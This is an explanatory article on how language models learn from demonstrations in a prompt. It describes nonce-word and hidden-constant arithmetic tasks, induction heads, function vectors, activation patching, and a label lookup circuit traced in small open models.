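# Nonce words and arithmetic as tests of how language models learn from examples in a prompt

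## Learning from examples in a prompt: the basic parts

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task specified in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each piece of text that might come next. The term "in-context learning" spread with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3 and showed that it could often do a task when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

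To find out how this works, researchers often use nonce words, which are made-up words with no established meaning, or simple arithmetic with a hidden or altered rule, so that the answer has to come from the prompt and not from pretraining knowledge (what the weights already encode about words, numbers and common tasks). A small prompt of this kind has four lines:

```
The train was late and dirty -> zorp
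Dinner with old friends was lovely -> wug
My new phone broke again -> zorp
The garden smells wonderful ->
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, worked examples that each have an input (the sentence) and an output (the label after the arrow). The last line is the query, an input whose output the model must supply. Most people will answer "wug", because "zorp" follows the complaints and "wug" follows the one cheerful remark. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave prompts in this format, mostly with four to twelve demonstrations, to three open models of three to four billion weights each.

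It is less clear how much of this should be called "learning". Brown and colleagues left open whether a model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The four-line prompt plausibly involves some of each, since any current model can already tell cheerful sentences from complaints but can only get the link between complaints and "zorp" from the demonstrations.

### Where the tasks come from

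Psychologists used made-up words in tests long before language models existed. In 1958 Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, showed young children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them a drawing of two and had them finish a sentence about them. Most children said "wugs". They could not have memorised a plural they had never heard, so the answer was evidence that they had learned a rule. The rule was incomplete, since many children who could say "glasses" failed to form a plural for "tass".

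In a related, informal demonstration, Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 one or more finished examples with invented words, then defined another invented word and asked for a sentence that used it. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a gift from an uncle that the speaker loved to play at home. For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it produced the past tense "screeghed", which is oddly spelled but has a plausible ending. They printed five completions and discarded none. Five sentences are too few to measure this ability well, and because the definitions were in plain English, the model could draw on plenty of ordinary vocabulary.

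Their arithmetic tests were more systematic, with ten kinds of problem, 2,000 random instances of each, and credit only for the exact answer. With demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 9–10% with five. On two-digit multiplication, it was 29.2%. To check for memorisation, the team searched the training data for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions.

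Those scores are too old to indicate how current models perform. In the GPT-3 tests, "plus" had its usual meaning, so the demonstrations could teach the model little beyond what kind of answer to give. Even with no demonstrations, the full GPT-3 outscored every smaller version that had them. Later experimenters kept the design but changed the rule itself, so the model has to work out the new rule from the demonstrations.

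### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

The models in all these experiments are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Common words are usually one token each, but an invented word may be split into several, as "zorp" is in at least one of Gao and Gao's three models.

The model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The list begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer in turn reads from the residual stream and adds its own result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers pass information to later layers only through this stream, which does no processing itself.

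At the start, the position of the first "zorp" holds information about "zorp" but nothing about late trains. Attention heads can bring in that information by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another. The other main component of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately, so it can transform information but cannot move it between positions.

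Each head has its own fixed matrices, which turn the residual stream x at a position into three shorter vectors:

- a query vector, q = W_Q x, at the position that receives information;
- a key, k = W_K x, at each position that might supply it;
- a value, v = W_V x, which holds what a position would hand over.

The query vector is internal to a head and is different from the query, which is the last line of the prompt. The head multiplies its query vector with each key to get a score. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, giving attention weights that add up to one. With only two positions, scored 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, passes the sum through an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. Query vectors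 and keys therefore determine where information comes from, while values determine what it consists of. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are entirely separable, and many experiments on nonce labels use this by changing only the keys or only the values at a position.

In these models, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The model computes its answer to the four-line prompt at the last position, the final arrow. There it converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The demonstrations can affect the answer only if information from them reaches that arrow by the end of the last layer.

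### Pairing and aggregation

This layout suggests two steps, pairing and aggregation. Pairing ties a demonstration's output to its input. Since each label comes after its sentence, heads can carry information forward from "late and dirty" to the "zorp" that follows. The position of the first "zorp" then holds both the label's identity and the fact that a complaint came before it. In aggregation, heads at the final arrow combine information from the demonstrations into one answer or one rule.

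Papers use different names for these parts. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied Google's model Gemma-2 2B and drew the flow of information as a graph over positions. In their notation, pairing is an edge from the input x_i to the output y_i of the same demonstration, and aggregation is a set of edges from all the outputs to the last separator. Readers of other papers may misread their term "contextualize", which refers to information passing from one demonstration to a later one and is neither pairing nor aggregation. Gao and Gao describe pairing as writing a key into the label token. The class of the sentence (complaint or cheerful remark) becomes the key that later heads use to find the position, and the identity of the label becomes the value they fetch.

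The term "aggregation" is deliberately vague about what the step produces. Attention heads at the final arrow might fetch the label of the most similar demonstration. They might also assemble a compact description of the task, which later layers apply to the query. The well-known mechanism for the first possibility is the induction head, and for the second it is the function vector.

### The induction head

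An induction head continues an earlier pattern. If [B] follows token [A] in the text and [A] appears again later, the head raises the probability of [B]. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in transformers with only two layers and no MLPs. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

1. At the position of [B], a head in an earlier layer attends one position back and copies information about [A] into the residual stream there. The position now carries a mark to the effect that [A] came just before.
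2. At the second [A], the induction head forms a query vector from the current token. Because of the mark, the key that matches best belongs to [B], one step beyond the earlier [A].
3. The head attends to that position, and its value carries the identity of [B] to the current position, where it raises the logit of [B].

If [A] has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes next to nothing.

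Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test that works on larger models. They feed a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. An induction head must show both prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means that during the repeat, the head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from the statistics of ordinary text.

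Literal induction gives the wrong answer on the four-line prompt. The last token before the answer is an arrow, and the three earlier arrows were followed by "zorp", "wug" and "zorp", so a head that matched on the arrow alone would tend to predict "zorp". The correct answer requires a match on what the garden sentence has in common with the dinner sentence, and the two share hardly any words. Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models contain looser induction heads, which match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that such heads might account for most in-context learning. They rated their own evidence for this in large models as medium and correlational. The heads that fetch labels in Gao and Gao's account fit the proposal fairly well, since they behave like induction heads that match on a sentence's class.

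### The function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a compact description of the task itself. One of their tasks was antonyms: the demonstrations pair words with their opposites, and the query is a new word. They first recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and averaged it over many antonym prompts. They then ran the model on spoiled prompts, with the outputs shuffled so that no rule connected them to the inputs, and replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The head's score was the rise in the probability of the correct answer:

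effect of a head = P(correct | spoiled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct | spoiled prompt)

They averaged these scores over many tasks and kept the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

Adding the vector to the residual stream makes the model do the task without demonstrations. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the accuracy of Meta's much larger Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in running text. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

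In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reported the task vector, which is similar to a function vector. In their example, the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and the answer is "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", so that the vector they saved could not already hold the answer for corn. They saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer, then inserted it at the arrow of a prompt that contained only "Corn →". Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reach with demonstrations, compared with 10–20% for a bare query. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a function vector comes from selected attention heads, while a task vector comes straight from the residual stream. *Understanding Task Vectors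 in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and works like a single representative demonstration.

A model's weights already encode antonyms and the colours of fruit, too. Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers a procedure but does not carry it out. No stored procedure maps complaints to "zorp", so success with antonyms does not show whether a function vector could work in the four-line prompt. Bakalova and colleagues suspect that such vectors matter less in some kinds of classification.

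### Activation patching and ablation

Both methods intervene inside a running model to test what a component contributes. Activation patching replaces an internal activation (any intermediate result, such as a head's output) with the corresponding one from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one layer's output with the saved version. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. A patching result always concerns the difference between two particular prompts, so this experiment cannot find the components that handle the language and grammar these prompts share.

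The direction of patching also matters. Suppose an answer depends on both of two components. Patching one of them from a good prompt into a spoiled one doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still spoiled, but patching one from the spoiled prompt into the good one breaks the answer and so reveals that component's role. Restoring a behaviour shows that the patched activations are sufficient for it in that setting, and breaking it shows that they are necessary.

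Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or, more often, by replacing it with its average over many prompts. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used averages to compare induction heads with the heads that supply function vectors in twelve models with up to seven billion weights. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. In models with more than one billion weights, removing the induction heads that did not also rank high as function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

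This result appears to contradict Olsson and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Some function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, so the two kinds are not wholly separate.

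Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of backup heads, which become active when another head fails and partly compensate for it.

### The margin

Patching and ablation need a measure of how far the answer moved, and accuracy is too coarse, because it registers nothing until the top answer changes. Gao and Gao use the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For the four-line prompt:

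margin = log P(wug) − log P(zorp)

When the margin is calculated with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the model gives the correct label, "wug", a probability of 0.22 and "zorp" 0.03, the ratio is a little over 7 and its logarithm is about 2, so the margin is about 2 nats. A margin of m nats means a ratio of e^m, which is about 2.7 for 1 nat and 7.4 for 2. A margin of 0 means that the model gives both labels the same probability, and a negative margin means that it gives the wrong label a higher probability.

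For labels of one token each, the margin equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. The margin suits transformers because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct effects on the margin roughly add up too. By contrast, the same 2-nat increase in the margin can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this kind of measure most when several measures disagree, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it.

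The margin between the two labels' log-probabilities doesn't show how likely either label is. Probabilities of 0.0022 and 0.0003 give the same margin as 0.22 and 0.03, although with the first pair the model would almost never produce either label. An intervention that only damages the model can also raise a negative margin towards zero, because it lowers the probability of the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two log-probabilities separately.

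## How made-up words and altered arithmetic limit the use of prior knowledge

A model can answer a prompt correctly without learning anything from its demonstrations. Suppose the labels in the four-line prompt were "negative" and "positive" instead of "zorp" and "wug". Any current model could use its training to classify "The garden smells wonderful" as positive, even if every demonstration had the wrong label. A perfect score would therefore not show whether the model had used the demonstrations.

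Nonce words and altered arithmetic are meant to ensure that this kind of recognition is not enough to solve the task. Judging how well they do this requires knowing what a solver could score without the demonstrations.

### One task in four versions

| Version | What the demonstrations pair | Score without the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural labels | complaint → negative, cheerful remark → positive | about 100% |
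| Exchanged labels | complaint → positive, cheerful remark → negative | about 0% |
| Nonce labels | complaint → zorp, cheerful remark → wug | 50% |
| Nonce inputs and nonce labels | words in "-om" → quil, words in "-ak" → zorp | 50% |

The last column is for a solver that knows the two permitted labels but ignores how the demonstrations pair them with inputs. It picks the label that fits the ordinary meaning of the query, or guesses if neither fits. The figures assume equal numbers of queries from both classes, and the correct answer is always the one the demonstrations imply.

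With exchanged labels, a model that relies on prior knowledge gets every answer wrong. But a model may also fail after learning the new pairing from the demonstrations, because the words' old meanings are stronger. Nonce labels remove that conflict. The model can still use prior knowledge to sort the inputs into groups, but it has to learn from the demonstrations which label goes with which group.

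Nonce inputs take away the ready-made sorting as well. These lines come from a longer prompt by Gao and Gao, which has six demonstrations for each label:

```
kludom trolom blidom -> quil
sturak grupak grodak -> zorp
dropom snukom plapom -> quil
grinom blorom skedom ->
```

The answer is "quil". The model has to learn from the prompt that the endings matter and which ending goes with which label.

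When a task has three labels, they can be rotated instead of swapped. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does this in a task about pairs of sentences, where "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". The paper also records how each model answers when given instructions without demonstrations. This is useful because it replaces the idealised 100% and 0% in the table with each model's actual performance.

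### The same problem in arithmetic

A model can solve an ordinary sum such as "47 + 5 =" from pretraining knowledge, as it can the version with natural labels. If every demonstration gives an answer that is one too high, the usual sum is always the wrong answer, as the usual label is when labels are exchanged.

A hidden constant works more like a nonce label. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, used prompts of this form, with five demonstrations instead of two:

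```
12 -> 17 # 40 -> 45 # 47 ->
```

The rule is to add a constant k, which is 5 in this example. The value of k ranged from 1 to 30, and the inputs ranged from 1 to 100. Without the demonstrations, the answer to the query "47 ->" could be any number from 48 to 77, so a solver that knew the rule and the range of k would be right 1 time in 30, or about 3%.

Hu and colleagues contrast the addition task with queries from earlier work on function vectors, such as "Taylor Swift ->". The name by itself suggests "singer", so a model may answer correctly without using the demonstrations. In the addition task, prompts for different values of k can have exactly the same inputs and differ only in their outputs.

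The model still needs to be able to add. The team chose this range of numbers because Meta's Llama 3 models can already add within it. Once a model has recognised the task as addition, a single demonstration is enough to determine k. The test therefore measures how the model finds and applies one missing number, and a model could pass it without being able to learn addition from examples.

### Random labels and exchanged labels

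With natural labels, demonstrations can matter surprisingly little. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the permitted set lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

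A random label is sometimes right, so the experiments also included prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. In multiple choice, it kept 97% of its gain from correct demonstrations.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the usual inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed, while the models relied mostly on pretraining knowledge to match inputs with labels. Min and colleagues assigned the random words to inputs at random, which left no rule to learn, so this result doesn't show that models cannot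 learn new labels.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did supply a rule. They swapped the labels in the demonstrations but scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would get 0%. When all the labels were swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means that it mostly followed the new labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell at most to the level of guessing. These included the largest model that Min and colleagues had tested, so the two papers agree where they overlap.

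Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost very little. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored near chance, while the largest scored above 80%.

Comparing the two kinds of label supports the worry about exchanged labels. On sentiment, the mid-sized text-curie-001 followed the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar" 74 points better than exchanged labels. It could evidently learn a pairing from the prompt but not act on one that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's smallest PaLM model 9.6 points better with unrelated labels, but none of the tuned PaLM models followed exchanged labels more often than chance.

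These models are long out of date, and we can't infer anything about current models from the size at which each ability appeared. The lasting finding is that a model's apparent ability to learn from demonstrations depends heavily on the labels.

### Splitting the margin into demonstrations and word meaning

Gao and Gao (November 2026) measured both influences on the same scale. They tested four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, and good or bad sentiment. They wrote four versions of each twelve-demonstration prompt, changing only the pair of labels: the symbols "foo" and "bar", the rare words "zorp" and "quil", the concept's own words (such as "animal" and "food"), and those same words swapped.

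Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows what the label words mean. With natural labels, both favour the correct answer. With exchanged labels, they pull in opposite directions:

- natural margin = R + P
- exchanged margin = R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with four billion weights, the natural margin was 5.40 nats and the exchanged margin was 0.35, so R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5. Across the three models with three to four billion weights, R was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and P about 2.2 to 2.7. In models of this size, the meanings of the words therefore affect the margin almost as much as the twelve demonstrations do.

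The same test on four sizes of Qwen3 gave these margins, in nats:

| Weights | "foo" and "bar" | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences cancel out, so it favours neither label when the labels are exchanged. The largest model favours the demonstrated label by a factor of nearly three. Both influences grow with size, but R grows faster. Wei and colleagues found the same trend, but here it looks gradual. Measuring accuracy instead of the margin may explain part of the abruptness in the older results.

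In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning increased both R and P to about two and a half times their previous values, with R reaching 7.30 and P reaching 6.75.

If nonce labels only removed the influence of word meaning, the margin with "foo" and "bar" would equal R. In the table, the model with four billion weights has a margin of 1.62 nats and an R of 2.87. Familiar words also seem to make the demonstrations easier for the model to follow. Gao and Gao trace this to additional attention heads that can carry a word like "animal" to the output but do little for an arbitrary token. A test with nonce labels therefore probably understates how well the same model uses demonstrations with ordinary labels.

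### When the labels override meaning

Another weakness of nonce labels is that the prompt contains the possible answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly such labels can steer a model. In its main task, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights read descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answer "dog" or "cat". Several models got 90–100% right with no demonstrations. After eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", every model got 12% or less of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced.

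Eight "cat" labels in a row are also reasonable evidence for the rule "always answer cat", as Liu acknowledges. In a second condition, which rules out that explanation, Liu labelled the demonstrations at random with five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). The models put 42–67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

Liu's conclusion that the models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of answers seems too strong. A third or more of the probability went to words outside the list, and a person asked to continue a column of nonsense words would be unlikely to write "dog" either. The demonstrated labels strongly influence the answer, but the model can still choose a word outside them when the labels are meaningful. In a further test with four animals, Liu demonstrated only the labels "cat", "bird" and "fish". Qwen3-8B still gave "dog"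 a probability of 41% on descriptions of dogs, about half of what it gave when "dog" was among the labels.

When the labels are nonce words such as "zorp" and "wug", a model that answers with one of them has shown only that it can identify which words are used as labels. Evidence that it learned the rule has to come from which label it picks, and copying can influence that choice too. In Liu's experiments, one correctly labelled demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. If the last label in a prompt is usually correct, a model that copies it will appear to have learned the rule.

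A hidden constant is safer in this respect. If the query does not repeat an earlier input, x + k cannot equal any earlier output, so the model cannot succeed by copying a whole output. The answer may still match an earlier input.

### What still leaks through

An invented word is usually made of familiar pieces, which can hint at its meaning. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the invented Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real diminutive ending. It splits "silargloipe" into four fragments that offer no such hint.

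In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up on hints like these. They asked five models which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, and compared the answers with those of 60 Italian speakers. Agreement ranged from 48.5% to 58.8%, and only one model, with one version of the instructions, was reliably above chance. A much simpler program called fastText, which represents a word by the overlapping strings of letters in it, reached 66.3%. This was close to the highest possible score, because the speakers disagreed so often that always choosing the majority's answer would have matched no more than about 71% of their answers.

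This is fairly good news for tests with nonce words, since the models did not seem to get much meaning from the pieces, but the pieces may still carry other kinds of information. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) traces where a model's knowledge of spelling comes from. In one dataset where the expected accuracy was about 50%, a model with subword tokens reached 58.2%, so the way a tokenizer splits words reveals something about their letters.

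Token embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream, also hold information about sound. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a word's embedding whether the word starts with a vowel sound. They trained it on regular cases such as "apple" and "banana" and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter is misleading. Using embeddings from a Llama model with three billion weights, the classifier got all 41 exceptions right. An invented word made of existing tokens may carry some of this information. If the invented words in one class sound or look more like nouns than those in the other, a model could use the difference without the experimenter noticing.

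Gao and Gao deliberately base their rule on spelling, using invented words that end in "-om" or "-ak". The full prompt is 149 tokens long in Qwen's tokenizer, or almost three tokens for each invented input word. If the ending is a separate token, the model can match that repeated token. Otherwise, it has to recognise the ending inside a larger token, which is a different and possibly harder task.

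Some numbers are much more common in text than others. Min and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues in which in-context performance closely tracked how often terms occurred in the training data. A model may therefore do better on 50 than on 87 for reasons unrelated to how it found k. To average over such differences, Hu and colleagues used each number from 1 to 100 once as the query when computing a typical activation for a given k.

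Tokenizers also differ in whether they keep a number such as 57 whole or split it into digits, which matters if only the first token of the answer is scored. For the query 47, the thirty possible answers run from 48 to 77, and ten of them begin with 5. A solver that ignores the demonstrations has a 1 in 30 chance of guessing the whole number but a 1 in 3 chance of guessing its first digit.

### Remedies

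Careful design removes many of these leaks. Experimenters can balance the labels, vary the order of the demonstrations, and swap which nonce label goes with which class from prompt to prompt, so that a preference for one label averages out. Wei and colleagues reversed the labels 0 and 1, because 0 may suggest "negative" and 1 "positive", and found that the reversal did not consistently hurt performance. Scoring the whole answer, as Gao and Gao do for labels of more than one token, avoids giving a model credit for a lucky guess at the first token.

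Another precaution is a control prompt that leaves out the information the model is supposed to use. Without one, some answers in *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) would have been mistaken for word learning. The paper tested whether models share young children's tendency to attach a new word to an object that doesn't have a name yet. Cacioli trained 45 small models on speech addressed to children and gave them short texts with a familiar noun and nonce words. A model seemed to show the tendency if it then gave a nonce word a higher probability than the familiar noun. This happened on an average of 2.7 of 8 items with the full text, but on 6.0 of 8 when Cacioli removed the familiar noun and left the model nothing to rule out. Cacioli attributes this to similarity between the nonce words' embeddings, which made the other nonce words more probable once one had appeared in the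 text.

The effect appeared even though Cacioli had tried to keep the nonce tokens from being too alike by starting each one from the embedding of a random rare noun, with a little noise added. Starting from the average of many nouns would have placed the nonce tokens close together, and purely random values would have placed them far from any noun.

Kim and Lee go further and control the embedding directly. Their test is a version of Berko's wug test at the level of tokens, and it concerns the choice between "a" and "an". Many models have reserved tokens, entries in the vocabulary that training never used. Kim and Lee turn one into a nonce word in four steps:

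1. They calculate the mean and covariance of the embeddings of ordinary words and draw a random embedding z with the same statistics.
2. They remove whatever z contains along the direction d, which is the direction that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds in the classifier described above. This leaves z − (z·d)d.
3. They add back a chosen amount α of that direction, which gives z(α) = z − (z·d)d + αd.
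4. They store the result as the reserved token's embedding and put the token in a prompt.

The prompt asks for an English translation of a Chinese sentence that means "I saw a", followed by the token. Chinese does not distinguish "a" from "an", so the source sentence does not indicate which article to use. Kim and Lee compared the probabilities of the two articles after "I saw" for 500 random embeddings and 30 values of α in three models. As α rose from the value typical of consonants to the one typical of vowels, the more probable article changed from "a" to "an" in all three models. Memory of particular words cannot explain the shift, because the token has no spelling, never appeared in the training text, and differs between trials only in α.

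This test has no demonstrations, and the model learned the rule for "a" and "an" in training, so the test provides evidence about a rule in the weights. The same construction could supply labels or inputs for a prompt with demonstrations. The model has to produce a label as well as read it. Kim and Lee's three main models use one set of embeddings for both, but in a model with separate input and output embeddings, the experimenter would have to set both.

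A controlled token still draws on prior knowledge, because it resembles ordinary words in every respect except the one under control. Without that resemblance, it might be useless to the model. When Wei and colleagues kept "foo" and "bar" as labels but replaced every word in the inputs with another word from the same prompt, even their largest models fell to guessing on almost all the datasets. Gao and Gao found a similar limit with classes that depended on parity or on a word's third letter. Their models did not represent these classes in an easily readable form, and no number of demonstrations made them usable. A model that fails on nonce inputs may therefore have failed to learn from the demonstrations, or it may never have detected the feature they were meant to show.

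## Pairing: how a nonce label is tied to its input and found again

A demonstration can help only if the model connects its label with its input. Gao and Gao traced this connection in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using base models, which have no instruction tuning. In their account, the labels in the prompt work as a small lookup table, which the model fills in as it processes the demonstrations and reads from at the query. Layer numbers below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, unless another model is being discussed.

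### The circuit on one prompt

Take the earlier prompt of invented words, in which six inputs in "-om" have the label "quil", six in "-ak" have "zorp", and the query is "grinom blorom skedom". In outline, the model gets to "quil" like this:

1. At each label token, *writer* heads in the middle layers attend back to the input and add its class ("-om" or "-ak") to the residual stream. The label's identity is already there.
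2. Heads in the early layers detect that the labels repeat. Other heads bring this signal to the final arrow, where it switches on the lookup.
3. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the query.
4. *Reader* heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the class stored at each label. They attend mostly to the six "quil" positions and copy the label's identity to the arrow.
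5. *Brake* heads lower the logit of the most recent label. The last demonstration in this prompt has the label "quil", so here the brakes work against the correct answer.

The stored class is the key in this lookup, and the label's identity is the value.

### Twin prompts

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching between *twins*, two prompts with identical tokens except in one span. They might differ in the sentence of the third demonstration, for example, or in the query. Because the tokens line up, every activation in one twin has a counterpart in the other. If the full change of prompt lowers the margin by 2 nats, and patching one group of heads lowers it by 1, those heads account for half of the effect.

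Gao and Gao compared each group of heads with random heads from the same layers. They also tested each group on new prompts, because heads chosen for a large effect on one set of prompts tend to look weaker on another. The unaltered model's margin varies a good deal between their sets of prompts, so each effect is best compared with the total from the same experiment.

### Separating the label from the class

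Swapping the labels "quil" and "zorp" throughout the prompt, while leaving every input in place, changes the correct answer from "quil" to "zorp". With twelve demonstrations, the swap lowered the margin in favour of "quil" by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original reproduced the full drop.

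The same patch would work in any transformer, even one with random weights, so its success isn't strong evidence that the labels' positions hold the information. The twins differ only at the label tokens, and that difference can reach other positions only through those tokens' keys and values. Once all of these are replaced, the rest of the model computes exactly what it would on the exchanged prompt. Gao and Gao prove this in an appendix and treat the result as a check on their code.

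Patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 accounted for 86% of the effect in Qwen. In the eight sharpest readers, patching the values changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it slightly in the opposite direction. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in layers 21–29 accounted for about half of the effect.

To test the key, Gao and Gao left the labels alone and changed one input. A label that used to follow a compliment now followed a complaint, say. In Qwen, on prompts with six demonstrations, this lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This time the same eight readers showed the opposite pattern:

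| Change to the prompt | Full effect (nats) | Eight readers' values | Eight readers' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

The last row is the control, which uses a new sentence with different words but the same class and length. As expected, the answer did not change. The label's position may store other information about the sentence, but only the class had a measurable effect on the answer.

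The evidence for the key is a smaller effect than the evidence for the value. The keys of the eight readers account for about a fifth of the 2.87 nats. A broader patch in layers 21–29 had an effect of −2.35 nats, which the main text attributes to the keys, but the paper's full table lists it as keys and values together. The broad patch therefore confirms only that the information passes through the label tokens. The comparison within the eight readers shows whether it passes through the keys or the values.

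Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why such controls are needed. Five heads in another Qwen model were necessary for adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring the main head's output repaired most of the damage from removing it. Moving that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. But a control patch that kept the operation the same raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.34 nats, so the head was carrying something much broader than the instruction to add. Gao and Gao's class signal does pass this kind of control test.

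### How the class gets into the label token

About twenty writers in layers 10–23 supply the class. For a task with two classes, they write a single direction u in the residual stream, and its sign indicates the input's class. The direction is the same whichever label follows, so the model can use one code for all twelve demonstrations.

No single writer carried more than 5% of the effect, although the top twenty together carried 64–92%. Removing six of the best candidates did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. This is evidence that pairing happens across a group of heads with a shared output, rather than in any one head.

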